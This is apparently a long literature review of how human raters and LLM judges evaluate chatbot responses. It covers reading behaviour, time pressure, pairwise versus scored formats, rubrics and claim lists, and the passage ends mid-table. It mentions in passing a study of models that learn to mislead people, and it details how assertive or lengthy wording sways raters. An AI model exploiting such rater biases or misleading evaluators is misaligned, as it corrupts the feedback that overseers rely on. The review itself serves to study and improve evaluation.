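In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people with master's degrees in a laboratory as they read pairs of responses, one after the other, and chose between them. The responses averaged only 58 words, and participants could skip topics they didn't know. Even so, their eyes never settled on about half of the words.

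Skipping half the words is not as bad as it sounds, because skilled readers normally skip about a third, mostly short or predictable ones, and still take them in. The higher figure suggests that the raters read more lightly than usual or that the equipment missed some glances.

The researchers also found that people spent slightly longer on each word of rejected responses than of preferred ones, perhaps because readers dwell on faults. But these labels came with the dataset, and the participants may have chosen differently. The result therefore doesn't show that people look longer at responses they go on to reject.

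*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary working conditions. Crowd workers questioned chatbots about topics of their choice, and the researchers used the workers' own webcams to estimate where they were looking about ten times a second. Workers saw two responses side by side in some tasks and scored one at a time in others. The researchers checked how much of the text each worker had looked at, read the summaries that workers wrote afterwards, and removed 24 of the 83 workers. Among the 59 who remained, some read steadily to the end, others went back over what they had seen, and some still barely read the response.

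On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a response. With longer responses, they spent more of their time on that part and moved on more slowly. If the sentence about leaving rice out overnight came near the end of the 450-word response, it would be where raters look least. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's voting site, cites separate evidence that the opening of a response has an outsized influence on preferences. It also warns that some users may not read both responses carefully before they vote.

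How people read also helped predict what they chose. Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred response about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding features of the workers' gaze and mouse movements raised this to 64%. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) found a similar link among 30 people who compared AI-made pictures. Neither result shows whether people prefer a response because they read more of it or read more of it because they already like it.

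The webcam data probably make crowd workers look more careful than they usually are. These workers knew that a camera was following their eyes, had picked subjects they wanted to learn about, and had to spend at least 90 seconds on the conversation. Webcam tracking is also imprecise, and mouse tracking is a good substitute only for longer responses, which people have to scroll through.

### Experiments with time limits

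Fast raters may differ from slow ones in ability, or may have had easier items. Researchers have to assign time limits at random to find out whether haste itself causes mistakes.

Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent headlines to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks. A language model had paraphrased some of the headlines and inserted falsehoods into others. At random, people got either seven seconds or unlimited time to read a headline, and then unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. The reading limit had no significant effect on ratings of true headlines, but it raised ratings of false ones by 0.22 points. The gap between true and false shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82, even though people could think as long as they liked before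 rating.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) also found that people under time pressure were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more inclined to call headlines true overall. If the same holds for ratings of AI output, hurried raters' scores would carry less information about which responses are right, but would not be more generous overall.

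In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with sufficient time were also generally better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy. But within this group, people who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for people without one. The difference is modest and the researchers urge caution about it, but it may mean that people will leave the checking to a chatbot even when they have time to do it themselves.

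In an older experiment, *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a search, with and without time limits. By contrast, these limits improved agreement with expert judgments, and quality was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document. A deadline may keep bored workers focused, and it does little harm when a glance at the right paragraph is enough, but a rater who has to look up a tax rule needs the extra time. This difference could explain why the results conflict, although none of these experiments compared the two kinds of task directly.

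Headlines and search documents are only rough stand-ins for chatbot responses, and experiments on chatbot responses have rarely isolated the effect of time. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* varied length without controlling reading time, so its results could reflect the amount of information, the time people spent reading it or fatigue. A study of models that learn to mislead people imposed time limits of 3 and 10 minutes, but as part of the set-up.

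No published experiment seems to have randomly varied both the time limit and the feedback format for judging AI text. The closest is *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which varied time pressure and when people saw an AI's advice. Without time pressure, people were about equally accurate whether the advice came before their own first decision, after it, or in a mixture of the two. Under time pressure, those who got the mixture were less accurate than the rest. The researchers call this limited evidence, and they varied the order of the task, not the form of the answer. Still, it suggests that a design that works well for unhurried people can fail for hurried ones, so a feedback format that gets raters to read when they have ten minutes might not do so when they have three.

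## Does choosing between two responses invite more shortcuts than scoring one?

In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two responses and chooses one, while in absolute rating the rater sees one response and gives it a number. Either difference, in what the rater sees or in the form of the answer, could change how much weight the rater gives a surface cue. Psychologists have studied both differences for decades, mostly with consumer goods and gambles.

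### What changes when the rater sees both responses

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one, while students who saw only one offered more if it was the undamaged one.

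Hsee argued that most people can't tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People therefore give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone when they see both options. In a later experiment with CD players, a similar reversal disappeared when Hsee told students the range of sound-quality ratings on the market. Once they could make sense of a rating by itself, seeing the other player no longer changed which one they valued more. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein applied the same explanation to reversals from many studies.

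The length of a response is probably hard to judge without another to compare it to. Few raters know how long an answer about reheating rice should be, but anyone can see that 450 words is more than 150. The same may be true of tone, since a confident answer looks more confident next to a cautious one. If so, length and tone should influence raters more when they choose between two responses than when they score one.

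But comparison should also help raters notice important omissions and errors. A rater who reads one answer may not notice that it leaves out a warning, but will notice if the other answer includes it. Contradictions are even more useful. In the rice example, the responses disagree about how long rice can be left out, which gives a rater who knows nothing about bacteria a reason to look it up. A rater who scores B alone doesn't have that reason. Contradictions help only if the rater reads far enough to find them, and comparison doesn't help when both responses make the same mistake.

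Scoring one response at a time has its own weakness. In an experiment by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one. Hsee concluded that separate judgments often depend on what is easy to evaluate instead of what is important. In a chatbot's response, a clumsy sentence is easier to evaluate than an outdated tax rule.

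Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, explain such reversals differently. They found that people average the parts of an option when they judge it alone and add them up when they compare it with another. Three strong points and two mediocre ones have a lower average than the three strong points alone, but a higher total. If raters treat paragraphs this way, a padded response should score lower than the original when each is rated alone, but win when the two are compared. Evidence from chatbot responses contradicts this, at least for obvious padding. When Bharadwaj and colleagues put a padded response next to the original, most raters preferred the original.

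An older theory suggests the opposite. According to the prominence principle, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988, people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose between two options than when they adjust one until it is as attractive as the other. A rater who considers accuracy most important might then give it more weight when choosing between responses. But adjusting an option requires careful trade-offs with both options in view, unlike scoring one response. The principle also can't explain the result with the CD players, because telling students the range of ratings did not change which attribute was more important.

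Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often choose between options side by side but then live with only one. A chatbot user normally sees one response, so the user may never notice a difference that decided a rater's comparison. The evidence that comparison makes people exaggerate differences is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the original experiments. According to FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalog of replications, people who saw the options together again exaggerated how much happier an author would be to sell 160 books than 80, but they did not exaggerate differences in kind. Length is a difference in amount, so comparison may exaggerate it.

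### Adding style to the losing response

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used LLM judges to compare the two formats directly in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of chatbot responses from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, and recorded which response each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. In one example, a chatbot had answered 15 to a puzzle about bus passengers, but the right answer is 38. The assertive version began "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

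When the judges compared the two responses again, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored the responses separately from 1 to 7, the rewritten one overtook the other in only about 9%. The style of the rewrite made almost no difference to these averages. The choice of judge mattered more, but bigger judges were not reliably better. An assertive rewrite changed 42.5% of choices by the largest Llama model in the test and 25.5% of choices by the largest Qwen model.

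In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used prompts with three formatting rules, such as a required keyword or a set number of paragraphs, and checked by computer that the responses followed all three. They told the judges to consider only these rules, so the correct verdict between the plain and restyled versions was a tie. When the judges scored each response separately, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge. When they compared the two directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

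Style could also move a chatbot up a ranking. When the researchers made the responses of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, these chatbots rose sharply in the ranking based on comparisons but moved less in the one based on scores.

This is the clearest evidence that comparison gives style more weight, but it has two important gaps. The first experiment had no neutral rewrite, meaning one that changed the wording but not the tone. Some pairs were probably so close that any edit would have changed the verdict, and a neutral rewrite would have shown how many. The judges were also fairly old language models. An LLM judge reads both responses in full and has no effort to save, so the 35% reflects what these judges gave weight to, not what they skipped. A tired human rater might rely on style more than they did, or might find the assertive version of a wrong answer irritating.

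Some evidence suggests that a confident tone sways people's scores more than it swayed these judges' scores. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people scored responses rather than choosing between them, and their ratings rose with assertiveness.

### Are scores robust or only coarse?

Scores might appear less affected by style only because they are coarser. Suppose a judge privately rates two responses 5.8 and 5.6 out of 7, and rewriting the weaker one to sound more confident raises it to 5.9. If the judge gives whole-number scores, both responses get a 6 before and after the rewrite, but if the judge picks the better response, the rewrite changes the pick. Style has the same effect on the judge's opinion in both cases, but only the comparison shows it.

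The way Tripathi and colleagues counted flips makes this a real possibility. The rewritten response had to beat the other one, so a rise from 5 to 6 that produced a tie did not count. On a one-point scale, every comparison would tie and there would be no flips. The researchers could have detected smaller changes, because they calculated each score from the judge's probabilities for all seven numbers, but the rate of exact ties suggests that they then rounded the result.

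Coarseness can't be the whole explanation, though. In a further test, one response followed all three formatting rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. Raters could usually identify the better response with either format. When the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when it had broken only one or two rules, while scores stayed about as accurate as before. If the scale were just too coarse to reflect differences in style, it would have had trouble reflecting a broken rule as well.

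Even so, a missing keyword is a definite fault that a judge can find without knowing the subject. The test doesn't show whether scoring responses separately would work as well when the fault is a false sentence in an otherwise good answer.

Coarse scores might be useful to a developer ranking chatbots, because a tie is better than a win based on a more confident tone. They are less useful for training, which depends on differences between responses.

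### How people's scores and choices differ

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the main comparison of the two formats with human raters, using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers scored the responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose between the two in each pair. The researchers combined three raters' judgments in each format, then checked whether the higher-scoring response was also the one raters chose.

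| Result for the pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favored the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favored opposite responses | 14.2% |

The two formats disagreed on about 59% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. They picked opposite winners on 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs for which both formats produced a winner. Bansal and colleagues found that the scores were closer together in these contradictory pairs than in the pairs on which the formats agreed, so the responses in many of them were probably hard to tell apart.

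One pair of responses shows how a contradiction can come about. The prompt contained the question of what *Age of Empires* is and an encyclopedia-style passage about the video game series. One response summarized the passage, while the other was longer and copied it almost word for word. Both broke off mid-sentence.

| | Summary | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from three raters | 4, 6, 5 | 2, 6, 4 |
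| Average score | 5 | 4 |
| Choices by three other raters | 0 | 3 |

The raters who chose between the responses praised the copy for its detail, and one said it had "more in depth information from the input". Two of the raters who scored it complained that it merely repeated the passage. Anyone who reads this prompt will recognize the copied text, and a rater who sees only one response can compare it only with the prompt, while a rater who sees two can compare them with each other and see that one contains more.

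Raters who chose the copy weren't necessarily taking a shortcut, since the copied text was informative and accurate. But a rater could have made the same choice without reading the passage, and judging by the scores, reading it seems to have mattered.

In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, though only of a particular comparison: raters scored the denser response higher but favored accuracy when they chose. In another of their published examples, raters choosing between two responses again leaned toward the richer one. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules, and both responses broke several. Two of the three raters who chose picked a rambling story about peeling an orange, and one of them called the alternative "kind of boring". The raters who scored the story gave it 2, 1 and 2 and listed the rules it had broken, while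 the alternative got 4, 4 and 5. The raters who chose also had no way to record that both responses had failed.

Raters sometimes catch an error in either format. When a response named a nonexistent player as Manchester United's leading goal scorer, all three raters who scored it gave it a 1 without seeing the correct answer. All three raters who chose between the two answers picked the correct one, and one mentioned checking Google. In a different pair, a response described an expensive restaurant serving English food as an "English-speaking restaurant" with "a range of prices". The raters who scored it marked it down, but one of the three who compared it with the accurate version preferred it because it "flows better". Comparison therefore doesn't always expose an error, but these examples are far too few to show in which format raters catch more errors.

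Length had no visible effect in either format. Preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, and average length didn't rise with the score. This is a weak test because the researchers capped responses at 128 tokens (words or parts of words), which limited how much they could differ in length and gave raters little reason to skim. Bansal and colleagues say the result doesn't mean people never prefer longer responses.

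### Is it the format or the rater?

Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between the people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 computer science students do both tasks at different times, on 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. A student's scores and choices matched 60% of the time. In another 28% of cases, the student had no preference in one of the formats. In the remaining 12%, the student favored opposite responses, which is close to the 14.2% that Bansal and colleagues found with different raters.

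Two students using the same format favored opposite responses at least as often, 19% of the time when choosing and 14% when scoring. So switching the format changed which response was favored no more often than switching the student did.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats measure related but different things. To establish that, they would have needed the students to repeat the same format, because some of the 12% may be ordinary inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found such inconsistency in people who scored identical exchanges differently.

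In their experiment, Dsouza and Kovatchev also found higher agreement for scores (0.48) than for choices (0.43), using a statistic that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence against the common belief that choosing is easier and therefore more reliable. Choosing does spare raters from having to share a standard for what deserves a 5. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of scores were above the midpoint, and people gave many responses a perfect 7. Some of these high scores may have been safe answers from raters who hadn't looked for faults.

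Researchers can change what raters see without changing the form of their answer. Bansal and colleagues collected scores with both responses on the screen and found that these ordered 58% of pairs differently from scores given one at a time. That difference is about as large as the one between scores and choices. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports a similar result for gambles. People's preferences depended on whether they saw the gambles together or separately, not on whether they chose one or put a price on each. Both results suggest that seeing the options together matters more than the form of the answer. If that is right, a buyer can't get the benefits of separate scoring by adding two score boxes to a side-by-side page. However, the 58% includes ties and ordinary inconsistency, so it is only a rough guide.

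### The format used for testing

Bansal and colleagues also found that a model can look better or worse depending on the format used to test it. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, using GPT-3.5 to supply both because human feedback was too expensive to collect in bulk. For each new prompt, Alpaca wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Raters compared the selected responses with those from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

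When human raters chose between responses, Alpaca's ordinary output won 33.9% of the time. Responses picked by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2% of the time, and those picked by the reward model trained on choices won 45.1%. When human raters scored the responses separately, training on choices no longer had an advantage. It raised the win rate by 4.3 points, compared with 5 points for training on scores.

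With people as raters, the evidence that each format favors models trained on it comes mainly from the test based on choices. Training on choices clearly did better in that test, but the difference in the test based on scores was too small to mean much. The pattern was clearer with GPT-3.5 as the rater and a different reward model. Training on scores won by 5.7 points in a test based on scores and lost by 3.4 points in a test based on choices.

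Testing a model with the same feedback format used to train it can hide the format's flaws. If raters give too much weight to confident tone when comparing responses, a developer who uses comparisons for both training and testing will mistake the extra confidence for an improvement. A separate test that uses scores, or one that counts factual errors, could reveal the problem.

### Ties and "no opinion"

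When raters can't tell which response is better but have to choose one, as on Lambert's slider, they need some other basis for the choice, and they can always use length or layout.

Buyers have a reason to discourage ties, because the usual way of training on comparisons needs a winner and a loser. Bansal and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training on choices, and the tie option on their form for human raters read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Still, the combined verdict was a tie for 30.9% of pairs, compared with 40.8% when the researchers derived it from separate scores. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment had no preference in 20% of their choices. People therefore seem much more willing to declare a tie than the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested, though the human raters were not comparing pairs known to be equal.

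Letting raters opt out has a drawback too. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, analyzed nine experiments in household surveys and found that "no opinion" options attracted the least educated respondents most. They argued that some of these people had opinions and used the option to avoid the work of reporting them. Offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Raters of AI output could likewise press a "can't tell" button to avoid reading the responses.

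Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, think this conclusion overlooks people who really have no opinion. They asked 4,810 American adults online about eight political issues and gave a random half the option to answer "don't know". People who knew little about politics used it most. Participants who had the option but still gave an opinion were more confident in their answers than those who never had it. One participant who had to take a side on the estate tax wrote to the researchers that the answer was "forced and therefore invalid". Leaving the option out changed the overall results on only some issues, generally by one to three percentage points.

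Elkjær and Wlezien expected people without an opinion to guess at random, which pulls the result toward 50–50. They acknowledge that such people might instead follow a simple rule of thumb, which could push the result in either direction. That would be worse for AI ratings, because if many undecided raters all picked the longer response, their votes would add up to a consistent preference for length instead of mostly canceling out as random guesses do.

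With a single tie button, the buyer also can't tell whether a rater read both responses and found them equally good or was unable to judge either. Separate buttons would let the buyer send the pairs that a rater couldn't judge to a specialist. To find out whether raters press the "equally good" button to avoid reading, the buyer could use golden questions in which one response has a serious mistake.

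## Do rubrics, checklists and lists of claims make raters look past the surface?

A rater can compare two responses or give an overall score by making one large judgment at a glance. Decomposition replaces that judgment with many small ones. For the question about storing and reheating rice, a developer might ask raters whether the response says how soon to chill the rice, whether it explains how to reheat it, and whether any of its advice is unsafe. To answer the last question honestly, a rater has to find the sentence about leaving rice out overnight, and neat headings don't make it easier to find.

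According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), developers now use rubrics of such questions, each given a yes-or-no verdict, to test how well models handle medical conversations, follow instructions and replicate research. Some also use the verdicts as rewards in training. Each prompt can have its own criteria, so the rubric for a prompt about rice can name the particular danger.

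Raters tend to agree more on specific questions than on overall scores. In *InFoBench* (2024), people gave responses to 50 instructions a score from 1 to 5, then answered yes or no to whether each requirement in the instruction was met. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was more than 0.19 higher for the yes-or-no questions. But the score always came first, so raters already knew the responses when they answered those questions. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), PhD-level raters checked research reports against rubrics and reached a kappa of 0.841 over 3,695 judgments.

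Two raters might reach a kappa that high by looking for a heading that matched each criterion, without reading the text underneath. They wouldn't reach it by ticking every box, because chance alone would explain their agreement.

### How a rubric can fail

The halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences judgments of particular qualities. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) takes the idea from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, and warns that fluent writing can lead raters to think a text is also truthful and complete. A rater who likes the layout of the longer rice answer may give it high marks for accuracy without checking anything, so that several of the rubric's scores reflect the same impression.

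Raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues had a checklist of error types but still missed most of the factual errors in assertive text. A halo effect could explain this, but so could a lack of time or knowledge.

An accurate score doesn't rule out a halo effect either. In *Where Student Teachers Struggle* (Kim, 2026), 161 student teachers scored three school essays on four criteria. Their accuracy depended on the criterion and the quality of the essay, and it was highest for the focus of the strong essay. Focus may be easy to see in a well-organized text, but a rater who simply gave the strong essay high marks on every criterion would also have been right about its focus.

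Raters can also tick boxes without checking. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared the medical records of 45 operations with video from the operating room. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the items on the safety checklist, but the video showed they had completed 47%. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* describes a Canadian hospital that reported its compliance from a separate form, not from the checklist itself. A buyer who accepts any fully completed rubric creates a similar incentive to fill in the form without doing the work, although raters record judgments, not actions as surgical teams do.

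People rating AI output may tick criteria too leniently too. In *OCTAVE* (2026), people tried out computer games that AI models had made and passed 75.9% of the 241 requirements they could judge, while an LLM judge passed 46.9%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), LLM judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts marked a criterion as violated, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts marked it as satisfied. The researchers think the judges were stricter about criteria that a response only partly met. The experts may equally have been generous, and we can't tell from these figures which side was right.

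A careful rater can still pass a dangerous answer if the rubric doesn't cover the dangerous part. Suppose the developer didn't foresee the false claim about leaving rice out overnight and wrote criteria only about reheating methods. A rater could then read the whole answer, apply every criterion correctly and give it full marks.

### Fifty-one lawyers, with and without rubrics

*JudgmentBench*, the study of how lawyers judge AI output, offers the most direct comparison of rubrics with pairwise choices. It used 30 tasks of the kind large law firms handle, such as drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase or outlining a reply brief in support of a motion to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

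The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw three documents, one at each quality level, and either scored them all with a rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. Experts had written a rubric for each task, with between 2 and 26 criteria. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
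|---|---|---|
| How often a single judgment favored the document meant to be better | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time | 1.92 minutes per pair | 4.74 minutes per document |

In the first row, a tie between two rubric scores counts as half a success, so flipping a coin would give 50% in either column. Comparison looks almost perfect in the second row because pooling the lawyers' judgments cancels out individual mistakes. If each lawyer is right two times in three, and they don't all make the same mistakes, a majority among a dozen or more will usually be right. Pooling can't correct rubric scores in the same way if the criteria don't reward what makes the better documents better.

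The intended order of the documents is open to question. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. But when the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better document, it chose the "excellent" one over the "good" one only 69 times in 100, and the "good" one over the "intermediate" one 67 times in 100. Some of the lawyers' "mistakes" may therefore have been sound judgments about documents that turned out better or worse than intended.

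The comparisons were also very quick. In half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. At a normal reading speed of about 250 words a minute, those extra words alone would take 2.4 minutes to read, longer than the median time for the whole comparison. Each document appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyers had often read part of the pair already, but they must still have skimmed a good deal.

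### When the longer document was the worse one

In the original pairs, the better document was nearly always the longer one, so always choosing the longer one would have scored 99.3%. The lawyers scored 66.9%, so they weren't always choosing by length. They did barely better when the difference in length was greater, choosing the better document in 65.7% of the pairs with the largest gaps and 64.0% of those with the smallest.

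The researchers then reversed the lengths. Twelve of the lawyers came back to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent document stayed the same, but the same model wrote a new version of the weaker one, meant to be longer than the excellent one by as much as the old version had been shorter. The lawyers had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time, but now they chose it 43.7% of the time, preferring the weaker document more often.

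To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, the researchers assumed that the reversal changed the direction of length's effect and nothing else. With Q for the effect of quality and L for the effect of length, both in percentage points:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%.

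In the full experiment, comparison beat chance by 16.9 points. Taking away the same 66% share leaves 5.8 points, or a win rate of about 56%, close to the rubric's 54%. This win rate is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that the share from 300 pairs applies to all 1,530, although the 300 included no comparisons between good and intermediate documents. Given the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the share, the corrected win rate could be anywhere from 51% to 60%.

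The rubric's 54% has not been corrected for length. A longer document has more room for the points a rubric looks for, so a correction might lower that figure too. On this evidence, comparison may have little or no advantage in accuracy over the rubric after correcting for length, but it is still much faster.

The whole 66% shouldn't be treated as shortcuts. A model that lengthens a legal memo may add analysis a client would want, so some of the new "weaker" documents may really have improved. A cleaner test would add words that contribute nothing, but lawyers might spot obvious padding, as raters did in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

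It isn't clear that experience helps. Lawyers with at least 20 years' practice favored the document intended to be better in 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.6% for those with three years or less, a very small group. Senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or they may have read less carefully. The original data can't separate these explanations because length and intended quality were almost perfectly correlated. In school essays, experience doesn't seem to make raters less influenced by length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* cites two studies in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did.

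### Why the rubrics barely separated the documents

The lawyers usually gave documents of different quality the same points on any one criterion. When the researchers compared excellent with intermediate documents criterion by criterion, 75.4% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent document got more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%.

There were probably so many ties because even an "intermediate" memo from a strong model contains most of the points in a rubric, though careless ticking could also produce them. In five rubrics that the researchers examined, 67 of the 84 criteria concerned the six intended qualities, but most of those 67 were about completeness. It is harder to write a criterion for how persuasive an argument is than for whether a memo mentions a deadline, and the researchers suggest that experienced lawyers recognize qualities like persuasiveness more easily than they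 can list them.

All eight LLM judges that the researchers tested also recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by using the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 favored the intended document 89.0% of the time when comparing and 46.5% when using the rubric. Time pressure doesn't explain a language model's poor results with 26 criteria, so the weakness probably lay more in the criteria than in the lawyers' effort. Document length may also partly explain the judges' success at comparison.

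The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether rubrics help raters catch mistakes, because the researchers did not plant false statements and count how many lawyers found them. A criterion requiring the correct filing deadline could lead a lawyer to notice a wrong date that they would miss in a two-minute comparison. Rubric scores also show a developer where a document fell short, so the researchers still recommend rubrics when someone needs that detail.

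### Showing each response as a list of claims

A developer can also split up the response while still asking raters a single overall question. In *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), raters still choose the more helpful of two responses, but they can see each one as a list of short claims. GPT-4 splits the responses. For example, it would turn a sentence saying that an actor has written and directed two short films into one claim about writing them and another about directing them. The page shows less relevant claims in paler gray and draws lines between similar claims in the two lists. The full responses stay on the screen.

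This should help raters find where two long texts differ, which is one of the hardest parts of comparing them. In the rice example, a line could connect the two conflicting claims about how long rice can be left out, making a rater less likely to miss the contradiction.

Shi and colleagues tested the page with 160 people, who each judged five pairs with the lists and five with an ordinary side-by-side layout. With the lists, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and judgments took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain grew to 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who said they were completely certain. That fits the theory behind the design, under which decomposition should help most when people are unsure.

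"Accuracy" here means agreement with crowd workers' choices in HH-RLHF, the same unreliable standard as in Wu's swapping experiment. If the lists helped a rater notice a mistake that the original crowd worker had missed, the rater's better judgment would be scored as wrong. The higher score may well reflect closer reading, but the lists could also have led raters towards whatever had impressed the crowd workers.

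The gain is also small in absolute terms. With 800 judgments in each layout, 4.7 points is about 38 extra matches, all from the same ten pairs of responses. Other pairs might give a different result.

The experiment also doesn't test the shortcuts that matter most. Shi and colleagues removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, along with questions that needed special knowledge, including cooking. The rice example would have been removed for both reasons. They also excluded people who answered in under ten seconds, who are the most likely to skip the reading.

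The lists may create new shortcuts. A longer response usually produces a longer list, so a rater can see at a glance which response makes more claims. A rater might also read only the claims in dark text, which the software picks out as relevant without checking whether they are true. One participant warned that people might study the separate claims and never read the response as a whole. Shi and colleagues accept this risk and say the design doesn't suit judgments about coherence, tone or style.

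In a smaller test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full design, 65.7% without the connecting lines and 63% without the shading. These figures are too close to show which feature mattered, if either did.

### Judging one clause at a time

Raters can also judge each small piece of a text and have a computer combine the judgments. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) studied this in *LongEval*, using summaries of about 200 words of biomedical papers and of science fiction stories around 5,000 words long. Raters judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that the source supported the summary's claims.

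In one format, raters gave a whole summary a single score. In the other, they marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of clauses that passed. Three raters judged each summary in each format. With clause-by-clause marking, the typical spread between their scores on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for summaries of the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of the biomedical papers.

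Some of that apparent gain in care is arithmetic. A score built from two dozen yes-or-no answers will vary less than a single score because random errors in both directions tend to cancel. Raters who passed almost every clause without checking would also end up with very similar scores. For the stories, the whole-summary scores came from an earlier study with different raters, which makes the comparison less exact. Both formats ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, so a developer who only wanted a ranking would have been more certain of the result, but the result would not have changed.

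A second test gives better evidence that the raters were reading. Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses by changing a name or other detail, or by reversing the meaning, and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% correctly. Highlighting the relevant passages in the source did not improve their accuracy. One rater reported trying to skim at first, then finding it easier to read the whole story before starting.

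Under the working hypothesis, a feedback format should make skimming inconvenient, as this one does. But the researchers did not have anyone give the altered summaries a single overall score, so the 93% can't be attributed to the format. They had also screened these freelancers and paid them for the hours they actually worked. A rater who earns a fixed fee per summary would have more reason to mark every clause as faithful and move on.

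Judging each clause separately is slow. The median judgment took 41 seconds, and the first five clauses of a summary took nearly two minutes each. At that pace, a summary with two dozen clauses would take roughly 15 to 25 minutes. To save time, Krishna and colleagues tried giving raters a random half of the clauses. The scores ranked summaries much as the full set did, but the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%.

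Checking half the clauses may be enough to estimate how many errors a text contains, but it can miss the only serious one. If the long rice answer contained 30 clauses and one was dangerous, a rater given a random half would have an even chance of not seeing it. Even a rater who checked all 30 and caught it would score the answer 29 out of 30, or 97%. Krishna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the clauses that matter more, but point out that people disagree about which ones those are.

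### Where the questions appear on the screen

Layout can change raters' answers even when the questions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. All five layouts covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
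|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
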